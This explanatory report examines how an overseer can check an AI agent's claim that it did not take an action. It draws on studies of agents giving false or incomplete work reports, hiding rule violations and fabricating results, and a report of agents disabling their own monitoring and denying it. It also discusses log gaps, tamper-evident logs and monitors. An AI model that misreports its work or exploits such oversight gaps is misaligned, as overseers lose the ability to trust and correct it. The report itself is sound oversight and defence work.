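An agent misstates its knowledge when it has the relevant evidence but its report contradicts or omits it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed something and then denied it.

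Larger studies show such misstatements are common, although most concern claims of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In one session, an agent said its change would make sure some database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same error, because the agent's code had thrown away every instruction to create a table.

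In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The contradicting evidence was in the agent's own context, so a lost message or a slow database can't explain these reports.

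Agents also leave rule violations out of their reports. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the instructions and the harness pressed the agents to finish, they broke rules found in company documents in 43.6% of runs. In a sample that an AI judge reviewed, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 violations, yet final reports often left the violation out. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found related behaviour in 11 models. When tools were broken, agents guessed results or made up files without reporting it, and instructions to behave better helped only a little.

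Guo and colleagues call this deception. *MCAIR* (2026) treats false reports of completion only as a mismatch between the report and the record, not as evidence of intent.

### Does a bias towards success make denials more credible?

If an agent was asked to make a payment and reports "No payment was made", it is admitting that it did not finish the job. An agent that tends to exaggerate its success has little reason to invent that, so the studies of false success are not direct evidence against the report. They do give reason to doubt "I changed nothing else", because that claim makes the agent's work look better. They also give reason to doubt "No payment was made" if the overseer had told the agent not to pay, because the agent is then claiming that it obeyed.

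Outside checks appear to reduce false claims of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents falsely claimed success at a rate of 3% where an independent process could verify their actions, compared with 44% to 52% elsewhere in the same benchmark. The two groups contained different tasks, so the checks may not account for the whole gap. According to the same study, AI models used as checkers tend to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done.

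A judge that examines the records can do better. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the transcript of the work before it. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. That is about 13 points higher than the same AI model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector can catch an agent that contradicts its own transcript, but it can't catch an unseen repeat, because the transcript doesn't contain it.

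A report that omits an action is weaker evidence that it didn't happen than a report that explicitly denies it. Across 5,115 programming sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions the agents had taken. This is partly unavoidable, since half of the sessions contained 59 actions or more and a typical report made four claims. But if reports normally leave out nine actions in ten, a report that doesn't mention a payment is almost no evidence that the agent didn't make one, so the overseer has to ask about payments specifically.

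### Training models to admit what they did

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a separate "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. During training, a second model scores the confession for honesty alone. An admission never lowers the main answer's score, which removes the incentive to hide a shortcut.

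OpenAI tested a model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. An overseer needs to know how often the model fails to confess when it has misbehaved. That rate is 4.4% divided by the share of cases with misbehaviour. To illustrate with hypothetical shares, the rate would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

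OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for instance when the model had not realised it had made a mistake. This is encouraging about the model's honesty, but its denials can still be wrong, because a model that doesn't know about a second payment cannot confess to it. The experiment was also small, and OpenAI presents it as a proof of concept.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether honesty carries over from easy cases to harder ones. Models trained to admit their own errors also became more willing to confess to hidden objectives. Those objectives came from written instructions, so the result may not hold for objectives that a model acquires in training. The method also helps only if the model can put its objective into words.

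### How much is a denial worth?

Suppose an overseer suspects that an agent made a payment it should not have made, asks the agent, and receives a denial. The value of the denial depends on how much more likely the agent is to deny the payment if it didn't happen than if it did. The following inputs are assumptions, not measurements:

- Before asking, the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the payment happened.
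- If it happened, the agent denies it 90% of the time.
- If it did not happen, the agent denies it 99% of the time.

Imagine 10,000 such runs. The payment happened in 500, and the agent denies it in 450 of them. It did not happen in 9,500, and the agent denies it in 9,405. The overseer hears 9,855 denials, of which 450 are false, so the chance that the payment happened after a denial is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.6%.

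The denial lowers the overseer's estimate of the chance that such a payment was made only from 5% to about 4.6%. Most denials are true, but only because such payments were rare, so the overseer could have been 95% sure without asking.

An admission would change the overseer's estimate far more than a denial would. Under the same assumptions, and if the agent always either denies or admits a payment, it admits 50 real payments and 95 that never happened. An admission therefore raises the estimated chance that a payment happened from 5% to about 34%.

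The next table keeps the 5% and 99% fixed and varies how often the agent denies a payment that happened.

| Chance of a denial if the payment happened (assumed) | Overseer's estimate after a denial |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

Li measured how often agents reported completion after causing a duplicate. An agent can report completion without denying the duplicate, so Li's 90% does not support the 90% in this example. The right figure will differ between agents, actions and ways of asking.

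The causes of false denials also limit how much honesty can achieve. Let *h* be the share of real payments that the agent has no sign of, because of an unseen repeat, a missing record or a weak read. Let *m* be the chance that the agent denies a payment it does know about. If it always denies the payments it has no sign of, then

chance of a denial if the payment happened = *h* + (1 − *h*)*m*.

If *h* is 60% and *m* is 75%, which are also assumed values, the agent denies 90% of real payments, as in the example. If training made the agent perfectly honest, *m* would fall to zero, but the agent would still deny 60% of real payments, and the overseer's estimate after a denial would be 3.1%. The estimate would fall to 0.5% only if the agent were honest and also saw nearly everything that its harness, its subagents and the services did.

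Asking the same agent again adds little. If the payment is missing from its record, the agent will deny it every time, so five denials are hardly better evidence than one. The overseer learns more by asking for details that someone can check, such as how many requests the harness sent, which key they carried, and when the last read-back took place.

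## When does an empty log show that nothing happened?

Even an honest agent will deny making a payment if it sees no sign of one, so an overseer needs a record that doesn't depend on what the agent noticed. Suppose the company told the agent not to pay invoice 118, and the agent reports that it made no payment. The overseer searches the company's log of payment requests and finds no entry for the invoice. If every payment request has to pass through a point that records it, and the entry would have survived until the search, then the missing entry shows that no request went out.

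When these conditions hold, an empty log of requests is stronger evidence than an empty payment ledger. The ledger can be empty because a requested payment hasn't reached it yet, but if nobody requested a payment, none will arrive later. In the original example, where the harness sent a request and timed out, a complete log would contain that request, and the overseer would know how many attempts to account for.

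Most real logs are incomplete. Suppose, as before, that there is a 5% chance of an unwanted payment, and that the log records 90% of such payments. In 10,000 runs, 500 contain a payment, and 50 of those leave no entry. The 9,500 runs without a payment also leave no entry. If a search of the log finds nothing, the chance that a payment happened is therefore 50 in 9,550, or about 0.5%. If the log recorded 99% of payments, the chance would be about 0.05%. These figures assume that the log is as likely to record this payment as any other. But a payment that someone wants to hide, or that a fault has sent by an unusual route, is more likely than most to be missing from the log.

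### A point that every request must pass

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a "reference monitor", a component that checks every attempt a program makes to use data or another resource. It should be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the name "complete mediation" to the principle that a system must check every access to every object. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation.

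Both works concern permissions, but a log has the same requirement. A gateway between the agents and the outside world can keep a complete log of payment requests only if no payment request can bypass it. The company could arrange this by giving only the gateway a credential that can make payments from the company's accounts. A web browser with a saved login to the company's bank would give an agent a way around the gateway.

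In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a recording point for coding agents. For one set of 84 runs, they confined each agent to a network whose only exit was a proxy, a program that logs traffic and passes it on. No connection by any other route succeeded.

### Writing the entry first, and keeping it

The harness can crash between sending a request and writing the log entry, so the order of the two steps matters.

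| Order | What a crash between the steps leaves | What a missing entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Send, then write | A request with no entry | Nothing certain, because a request may have gone out |
| Write, then send | An entry with no request | No request went out |

The harness therefore has to write "about to pay invoice 118", wait until the disk confirms that the entry is stored, and only then send the request. A missing entry then proves that no request went out, although the harness may now log a request that it never sends. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which computers that don't trust one another check each other's logs, and each computer logs a message before sending it.

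The harness also has to hold the payment back if it cannot write the entry. Logging software often drops entries instead when its buffer or disk is full, because a lost entry usually matters less than an interruption to the service. A log can also be empty because the logging program stopped. If the program writes a numbered entry every minute, even when nothing else happens, a gap in the numbers shows when it wasn't running.

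An illustrative case by Zhao shows why a log entry must be preserved after it is written. A firm's policy requires a person to approve certain emails through a server that logs each approval. For one email, the log is complete for the relevant period and contains no approval, so the email broke the policy. For another, the log also shows no approval, but the firm lost the relevant hour of the log while moving its storage. The second email may have been approved, so an auditor cannot tell whether it broke the policy.

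### What each log misses

| Log | What it can contain | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | The tool calls the model wrote and the results it received | Requests the harness silently repeated, other agents' actions, and text that a summary replaced |
| The harness's log | Every request the harness sent | Requests from other programs, such as a script the agent started |
| A network gateway's log | Every request that left through the gateway | Requests by other routes, and the contents of requests the gateway cannot decrypt |
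| The payment service's log | Every request that arrived and every payment the service made | Requests that never arrived, and payments through other companies |

Only the payment service's log can show directly whether the service paid. But if the overseer wants to know whether the agent tried to pay by any route, the gateway's log may be more useful.

Harness logs have a further weakness, because the harness writes them and its own conduct is in question. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that the framework could only add to, but the framework itself wrote the entries. The other thirteen had no such log.

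Their tests also uncovered an unplanned gap. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Those calls had no effect because the harness rejected them, but an overseer who used such a record to show that the model had never tried to make a payment could be wrong.

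Careful reading doesn't reveal omissions of this kind. Dai and colleagues made another harness leave a reply out of its record in 14 runs and asked two AI models whether each record was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same for 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

A search can also come back empty when the log does contain an entry for the payment. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage (whether an action appears in the log) from fidelity (whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action). If the log contains only "payment tool called, 12:00", a search for "invoice 118" finds nothing. The overseer would have to rule out every payment entry that lacks an invoice number.

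### Comparing two records

An overseer can test a log by comparing it with one that somebody else keeps. Tracing the company's entries to the service's records shows whether the logged payments happened. To find payments the log left out, the overseer also has to start from the service's records and look for each payment in the company's log.

| | The service has a payment for invoice 118 | The service has no payment for invoice 118 |
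|---|---|---|
| The company's log has a "sent" entry | The payment went through. The overseer still has to check the amount and look for duplicates. | The request failed, got lost or is still in progress. A final status from the service would settle it. |
| The company's log has no "sent" entry | A request bypassed the log, the log lost an entry, or someone else paid. | The records agree that there was no payment, but both could have missed one. |

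The bottom-left result is the most useful for judging the log. It shows that the log cannot support other claims that nothing happened until someone explains the gap, which may have an innocent cause. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the extra email by another route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To settle this, the gateway would have to record which program sent each email.

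When neither log contains a payment, the overseer has to ask what both could miss. If the agent paid through a second payment company by a route that avoids the logs, the harness's log and the first company's ledger would both be empty, so their agreement would not be evidence against such a payment.

Dai and colleagues tested a comparison of this kind. Their sandbox kept its own ledger of the messages between harness and model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. They removed, added or rewrote one item in each of 66 harness records. A program that compared the records with the ledger detected 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed the program's rules before these runs.

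The source of the second record also matters. In 14 other runs, the researchers changed any "failed" software test results to "passed" before they reached the model or the harness's record, so the log of messages to the model contained the same false results. The log of processes still had the exit code, a number that showed whether each test had failed, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide. Similarly, if a faulty harness sent the model a false report that the service had declined invoice 118, a log of messages to the model would contain the same error. The overseer would need a record from the gateway or the service.

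### How readers can detect changes to a log

A company that controls its own log could delete the entry for invoice 118 before anyone looks. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

The simplest version is a hash chain. In PeerReview, the hash of entry *k* is

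*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁ || *s*ₖ || *t*ₖ || *H*(*c*ₖ)),

where *H* is the hash function, *s*ₖ is the entry's sequence number, *t*ₖ its type and *c*ₖ its content, and || means that the items are joined together. Each hash depends on the one before, so the latest hash depends on the whole log.

1. The logger adds an entry and computes its hash from the entry and the previous hash.
2. The logger signs the latest hash and gives it to someone outside the company. This signed hash is a commitment to everything in the log so far.
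3. Later, a reader obtains the log, recomputes every hash and compares the result with the commitment.

If the company deletes the entry for invoice 118 from the middle of the log, the recomputed hash no longer matches the commitment. This check works only because someone else holds the commitment. Otherwise the company could delete the entry and compute a new chain.

Cutting off the end of a log is harder to detect, because the earlier hashes stay the same. Suppose an outsider received the last commitment at 12:00, and the logger recorded the payment at 12:04. The company can remove everything after 12:03, and the shortened log still matches the 12:00 commitment. A commitment made at 12:05 would expose the cut.

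Checking a long chain also takes a lot of data. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree instead. The logger hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of eight, the logger supplies the entry and three other hashes: one for the neighbouring entry, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other four entries. The reader recomputes the root from these and compares it with the signed root. In a log of 80 million events, such a proof took 3 KB in the paper's prototype, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB.

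The same tree allows a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a reader holds a signed root for entries A, B and C, and another for entries A to G. The logger sends five hashes, two for the pairs AB and EF and three for the single entries C, D and G. The reader recomputes the old root from AB and C, treating the rest of the tree as empty, and the new root from all five. If both match the signed roots, the first three entries have not changed.

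A dishonest logger can still keep two versions of the log, showing the auditor the one with the payment and the overseer the one without it, and each reader's checks will succeed. To detect this, readers have to compare the signed roots they received and ask for a consistency proof between them, which the logger cannot supply. Crosby and Wallach suggest that those who submit entries pass the commitments they receive on to auditors, or that the logger publish its commitments where everyone can get them. They also stress that somebody has to carry out these checks regularly, because changes to a log go undetected if nobody examines it.

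These methods protect entries after they are written, but they don't ensure that the logger writes them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness's record, then made the harness leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, while the ledger outside the harness revealed every omission and invention. Zhao's argument about two histories with identical logs also applies, because signing or chaining the entries doesn't reveal what the operator left out.

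### Proving that an entry is absent

A Merkle tree in chronological order allows short proofs that an entry is present, but not that one is absent, because the entry could be anywhere in the tree. If the logger sorts the entries by invoice number instead, it can prove that there is no entry for invoice 118 by showing that the entries for invoices 117 and 119 are in consecutive positions. An entry for invoice 118 would have to be between them.

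The proof is short even for a large log. A tree with 20 levels above its entries can hold 1,048,576 of them. Two neighbouring entries share part of their path to the root, so proving both takes between 19 and 38 hashes. With 32-byte hashes, that is at most 1,216 bytes, plus the two entries and the signed root. Listing the hashes of a million entries would take 32 MB.

The proof assumes that the whole tree is sorted by invoice number. A dishonest logger could put invoice 118 between 502 and 503, and 117 and 119 would still be neighbours. Either someone has to check the order of the whole tree, or the invoice number has to determine each entry's position, so that a reader knows where to look.

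The internet's naming system, DNS, has used signed proofs of absence for years. A DNS server answers questions about names such as example.com, and DNSSEC adds signatures to its answers. If someone asks for beta.example.com and that name doesn't exist, the server can return a signed record showing that the next name alphabetically after alpha.example.com is delta.example.com. The domain's operator can sign these records in advance, so the server doesn't need the signing key. However, anyone can follow the records from name to name and list the whole domain. A later version reduces this problem by sorting hashes of the names. A payment log sorted by invoice number would have a similar privacy problem, because a proof that invoice 118 is absent reveals the invoice numbers on either side of it.

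In DNS, a name missing from the operator's list does not exist, because the list determines which names exist. A payment log only describes events that happen elsewhere. Even if a proof correctly shows that invoice 118 is not in the log, a payment may still have been made. It could have bypassed the log, been recorded by the logger under another invoice number, or arrived after the logger signed the root. In a separate paper, Crosby and Wallach (2009) study structures that let readers verify whether an item is in a set stored on an untrusted server. The set's author supplies the information that prevents the server from lying, but a reader still has to trust that the author entered everything.

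### Why omissions are harder to prove than wrong actions

PeerReview assigns each computer several others as witnesses. They fetch its log and replay the recorded inputs through a correct copy of its software. If the copy's outputs differ from those in the log, the witnesses have proof of a fault that anyone can verify, and PeerReview marks the computer as "exposed".

If a computer fails to respond, there is no signed message to use as proof of a fault, and Haeberlen and colleagues point out that the missing message may only be late. PeerReview marks the computer as "suspected" until it responds, and other computers can refuse to communicate with it in the meantime. Similarly, if a harness stops delivering log entries, an overseer can suspect that it is withholding them, but the network may be down.

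PeerReview makes it harder to leave a message out of the log by involving the recipient. The sender attaches a signed hash that commits it to a log entry for the message, and the recipient discards any message without a valid one. If the sender later removes the entry, the recipient can use the hash to prove it. A payment service could likewise refuse any request that didn't come with a commitment to an entry in the company's log. An empty log would then show that this service had accepted no request, provided the company could not show different versions of the log to different readers.

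This protection fails if the sender and recipient cooperate in hiding a message, because neither will produce the proof. Replaying also requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so witnesses could replay a harness only if its log included the model's replies as inputs. Logs also cannot grow forever, but Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping entries for months, because evidence of a fault may appear only after a long outage.

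### Signed records of agents' actions

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. The runtime (called the harness in this report) signs one receipt for every tool call, and a checker compares the agent's statements with the receipts. The checker can detect a call that the agent invented, which has no receipt, and a call that the agent left out, which has a receipt that the agent never refers to.

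The proposal describes this set of receipts as complete, and the receipts would expose an agent that received a payment confirmation and then denied the payment. But they cover only the tool calls that the runtime handled. A script that the agent started could send a payment without a receipt. If the harness silently repeated a request three times, one receipt could represent four attempts. The overseer also has to trust the runtime, which wrote false records in the experiment by Dai and colleagues.

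*Notarized Agents* (2026) has the receiving service sign the receipt instead. The agent's owner can query a log of these receipts and check each signature against a list of known services. A hijacked agent cannot forge the receipts because other parties sign them. This comes much closer to recording the effects, but a service that hasn't adopted the scheme issues no receipts. An overseer who finds no receipt for invoice 118 can rule out payments only through services that have adopted the scheme and reliably issue receipts. A service is reliable in this way only if it stores each receipt in the same step as the payment, as *When AI Agents Commit* requires for database changes.

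Zhao reviews a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that requires tamper-evident audit records for AI agents. The minimum fields include the action the agent requested but omit details such as the recipient, which security guidance from the nonprofit OWASP says to log. Without the supplier and the invoice number, an overseer could not match an entry to a payment. Zhao recommends that guidance also require a second system, such as a gateway, to log every class of consequential action, and require a routine comparison of the two records.

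### What a cloud audit log omits

What an empty log shows depends on its settings. By default, CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud computing business, records management events, such as starting a server or changing a user's permissions. It doesn't record data events, such as reading, overwriting or deleting a file in Amazon's S3 storage, unless the customer turns this on and pays for it. If an agent deleted the file containing invoice 118, a search of the default log would find no record of the deletion, however long the overseer waited.

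Events that CloudTrail records appear within about five minutes on average, according to Amazon's documentation, but Amazon doesn't guarantee this. An overseer who searches two minutes after the agent's run could miss a changed permission. The built-in event history also goes back only 90 days, so customers who need older entries have to store them separately.

CloudTrail has an optional feature that makes tampering with its logs detectable. Every hour, it produces a signed file that contains the hashes of the log files it delivered and is linked to the previous hour's file. It does this even when there are no log files, so the customer has signed evidence that CloudTrail delivered none. But CloudTrail records only the kinds of event the customer has chosen, so someone could delete invoices without leaving a log entry if the customer hadn't chosen to record those deletions.

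### When a court accepts a missing record

US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that what it states is true. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for business records if someone with knowledge of the event, or someone they informed, made the record at or near the time, as a regular practice of the business. Rule 803(7) extends the exception to missing entries, so a party may use one to show that something did not happen if the business regularly kept records of such matters and the opponent does not show a lack of trustworthiness.

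*§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records*, a section of a legal treatise, gives the example of a stolen rental car. To show that no customer had rented the car at the time, the prosecution can use testimony that a search of the rental company's computer found no rental. The inference is reasonable because a rental company has a strong interest in recording every car it hands over.

As with public records, regular record-keeping is enough. A company could use its payment log to argue that it never paid invoice 118, and would not have to prove complete mediation, meaning that every payment had to go through the logged system. Its opponent would have to give a reason to distrust the log, for example that the agent could also pay through a browser. An overseer has no opponent to look for such routes, so the overseer has to look for them before relying on the log.

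The UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* notes that virtually no criminal appeals in North Carolina mention these two rules. That doesn't prove that nobody uses them, because published appeals don't record everything that happens in trial courts. Many trials never lead to an appeal, and an appeal may concern something else.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Fujitsu supplied the British Post Office with Horizon, a computer system for branch accounts. Courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran the branches, in cases that relied on shortfalls shown by Horizon. For years, the Post Office denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

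In December 2019, the High Court found that Fujitsu could alter and delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, according to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. A briefing for a subcommittee of the Post Office board states that the Post Office had accepted before the trial that Fujitsu could edit branch data remotely.

The logs could not have supported a claim that Fujitsu had left a particular branch's accounts alone. There were no logs of Fujitsu's privileged access before 2009, and from then until 2015 they recorded only when users logged on and off. The lack of any record of a change was therefore no evidence that Fujitsu had played no part in a shortfall in 2005. If the shortfall was in 2012, a log could show that a Fujitsu employee had been connected, but not what the employee had done.

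The judge concluded that Fujitsu had probably used such access about once a day over the system's lifetime. If that average held from 2000 to the end of 2008, Fujitsu used it more than 3,000 times without a log. Fixing faults in this way is maintenance, and Saltzer and Schroeder had insisted that complete mediation should apply during maintenance too.

Subpostmasters had little chance of filling the gap with their own records. They could access their transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and only the Post Office could ask Fujitsu for the more detailed audit data. They also couldn't record in Horizon that they disputed a figure and had to telephone a helpline instead, so the absence of a dispute in Horizon didn't show that a subpostmaster had accepted a shortfall. Without usable logs, the assurance that nobody had changed a branch's accounts depended on the false claim that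 remote changes were impossible.

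## Can an overseer show that the action was impossible?

The Post Office's claim that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely was false, but a claim that an action was impossible can be good evidence if someone has checked it. Suppose again that the company told the agent not to pay invoice 118. If the agent never had any way to make a payment, the overseer can believe that it made none without searching the logs.

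"It could not have paid" is a stronger claim than "it did not pay", because an agent may be able to pay and simply not do so. Yet the stronger claim can take less evidence. To show from records that the agent did not pay, the overseer has to account for everything it did. To show that it could not, the overseer needs only three facts:

- Every payment from the company's accounts requires a credential from a known list.
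- At no point in the run could the agent use one of those credentials.
- The agent could not get a person or another program to use one for it.

These facts are as easy to check for a run of ten thousand steps as for a run of ten, and they don't depend on the agent's honesty or memory. They don't help with the original timeout, because the harness had a working credential and used it. Even then, limits on the credential could show that the agent paid nobody else.

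### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that it forbids some "bad thing" from ever happening. Safety properties meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
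- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- If a run breaks the rule, it does so after a finite number of steps.

"The agent never pays invoice 118" meets all three conditions, but "the agent eventually pays invoice 118" does not, because however long the agent has gone without paying, it might still pay. A monitor therefore never reaches a point when it should step in, and halting the agent would only prevent the payment. Although it is harder to prove from records that an action didn't happen than that it did, a monitor that can only halt a program can guarantee that an action won't happen but not that it will.

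One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which it halts the program if the program tries to send a message. A company could use the same design to stop an agent from making payments after it has opened an email from outside the company, which might contain a forged invoice.

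The monitor must see every relevant step (complete mediation), be protected from tampering by the program, and be able to stop the forbidden step. A rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because a monitor can't stop time. Similarly, a monitor in the harness can't enforce "no payment after 12:02" if the request is already in the payment service's queue.

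Someone also has to define the forbidden step correctly. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The rule about messages works only if its definition of "send" includes them all, and a rule against payments has to cover every way to pay.

### Limits on what the agent can pay

| Limit | What it rules out | What remains possible |
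|---|---|---|
| The agent has no payment credential | Any payment the agent could make directly | A payment by a person or program that has a credential |
| The credential covers one supplier and 480 dollars | With that credential, larger payments and payments to anyone else | A payment of up to 480 dollars to that supplier |
| The only network gateway blocks payment services | Requests from the agent to those services | A payment by a service that the gateway allows |
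| A queue holds each payment for release | Any payment through the queue before its release | A payment after release, including a late commit |

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes software for running agents' actions and notes that withholding all credentials trivially makes a model safe but also less useful. An agent without a payment credential could still match invoice 118 to an order and prepare the payment for a person to send. For other tasks, a partial restriction may be enough, such as permission to read email but not send it.

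Patil and colleagues also suggest replacing a real key in the model's input with a dummy, so that neither the model nor the company hosting it sees the real one. This protects the key from theft, but it doesn't make a payment impossible. If the harness puts the real key back before sending a request, the agent can pay with a key it has never seen. The overseer therefore has to check which requests the harness will carry out, as well as which secrets the model knows.

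Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token, which lets one seller charge a customer's stored payment method up to a maximum amount before the token expires. A token for 480 dollars would also guard against a double payment, since reaching the amount limit is one of the reasons for deactivating a token listed in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*.

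But in Stripe's arrangement, the agent's own account stores the payment method, and the agent chooses the seller, the amount and the expiry. The token restricts only what the seller can charge. To restrict what the agent can spend, the company would need a separate program that creates the token and gives the agent only that token.

### Holding an action until it is safe to release

An agent whose job is to pay invoices needs some way to pay them. The company can still make it impossible for a payment to go out before a check. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that does this for actions nobody can undo. It groups related actions into a transaction, and an adapter (a short piece of code for each tool) assigns every action to a class. Reversible actions run at once, and Atomix tries to undo them if the transaction fails. Irreversible ones wait. For invoice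 118, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the payment tool. The adapter stores the call without sending it and tells the agent that the payment is queued.
2. The software that coordinates the agents seals the transaction, after which no further action can join it.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, such as another agent's update marking the invoice as disputed.
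4. If a step has failed, or the information the agent relied on has changed, Atomix discards the stored call. Otherwise it sends the payment.

If Atomix discards the call, no request has left the company. The overseer can therefore establish, without asking the payment service, that the payment did not happen and cannot commit late.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested each method in the table on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because another step had failed or timed out.

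| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo earlier actions after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and run again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the emails in the wrong class | 300 |

All the methods delivered 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking everything. Two older techniques also let no wrong emails through, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Each step took 7.7 microseconds with Atomix and 0.8 without it, a small delay given that a typical tool call takes at least 50 milliseconds.

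The last row of the table matters for payments because Atomix holds only the actions that its adapters classify as irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues let payments run immediately, as reversible actions do, if the payment service accepts idempotency keys. That may suit a company that wants to avoid paying an invoice twice. But to claim that no payment could go out before it was checked, an overseer would have to put payments in the irreversible class.

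Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In a test with 22 invalid actions, all 22 got through with Atomix alone, and none did when the researchers added a check of the actions' content. Once Atomix releases a payment, the request can time out like any other.

### Checking a whole task at once

Some actions look harmless one at a time but cause harm together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a system failure by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarising them and preparing a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the summary might carry the key into the message. Similarly, an agent handling invoice 118 might read an email announcing new bank details, update the supplier's record and pay the new account. A check of the payment alone would find the right supplier and the right amount.

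Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, therefore delays the effects of the whole task. The agent changes a private copy of the company's files, and outgoing actions wait in an "outbox". Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. When the task ends, Cordon checks it as a whole and either releases the changes and actions or discards them. The outbox also records whether each action is pending, released or cancelled, so a cancelled payment leaves positive evidence of its cancellation.

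The researchers wrote 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The test favours Cordon, because the team designed the workflows around the kinds of risk it tracks, but it shows how much a step-by-step check can miss. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command secretly added data to a file that controls remote access. Cordon ran the command on the private copy and could detect the change before it took effect.

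When the experimenters' policy approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of 22.7%. A person who read the invoice would probably take longer than that policy did. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Chen and colleagues limit their guarantee to actions Cordon can observe. When a tool's effects are opaque, Cordon either blocks the tool or records that the action crossed the boundary. The record is useful for an investigation, but only blocking supports a claim that the action was impossible.

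### How the argument can fail

An overseer may be wrong about a system's permissions. Anthropic ran tests in environments that it wrongly thought were offline. Cordon blocks a command's network access by default and opens it only to a list of permitted addresses. This is safer than listing the forbidden ones, but someone still has to get the permitted list right. An overseer can check whether payments are blocked by attempting a one-cent payment with the agent's credential. The test costs at most one cent, and a refusal shows that this way of paying was blocked at that moment.

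Permissions can also change during a run. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent can silently acquire new tools even when hardware has verified the code it runs. The settings an overseer reads now may not have applied earlier, so the overseer also needs a history of changes. An agent that can edit its own permissions can do anything it could permit itself to do. In Schneider's model of access control, the monitor therefore has to check the granting of a right like any other step.

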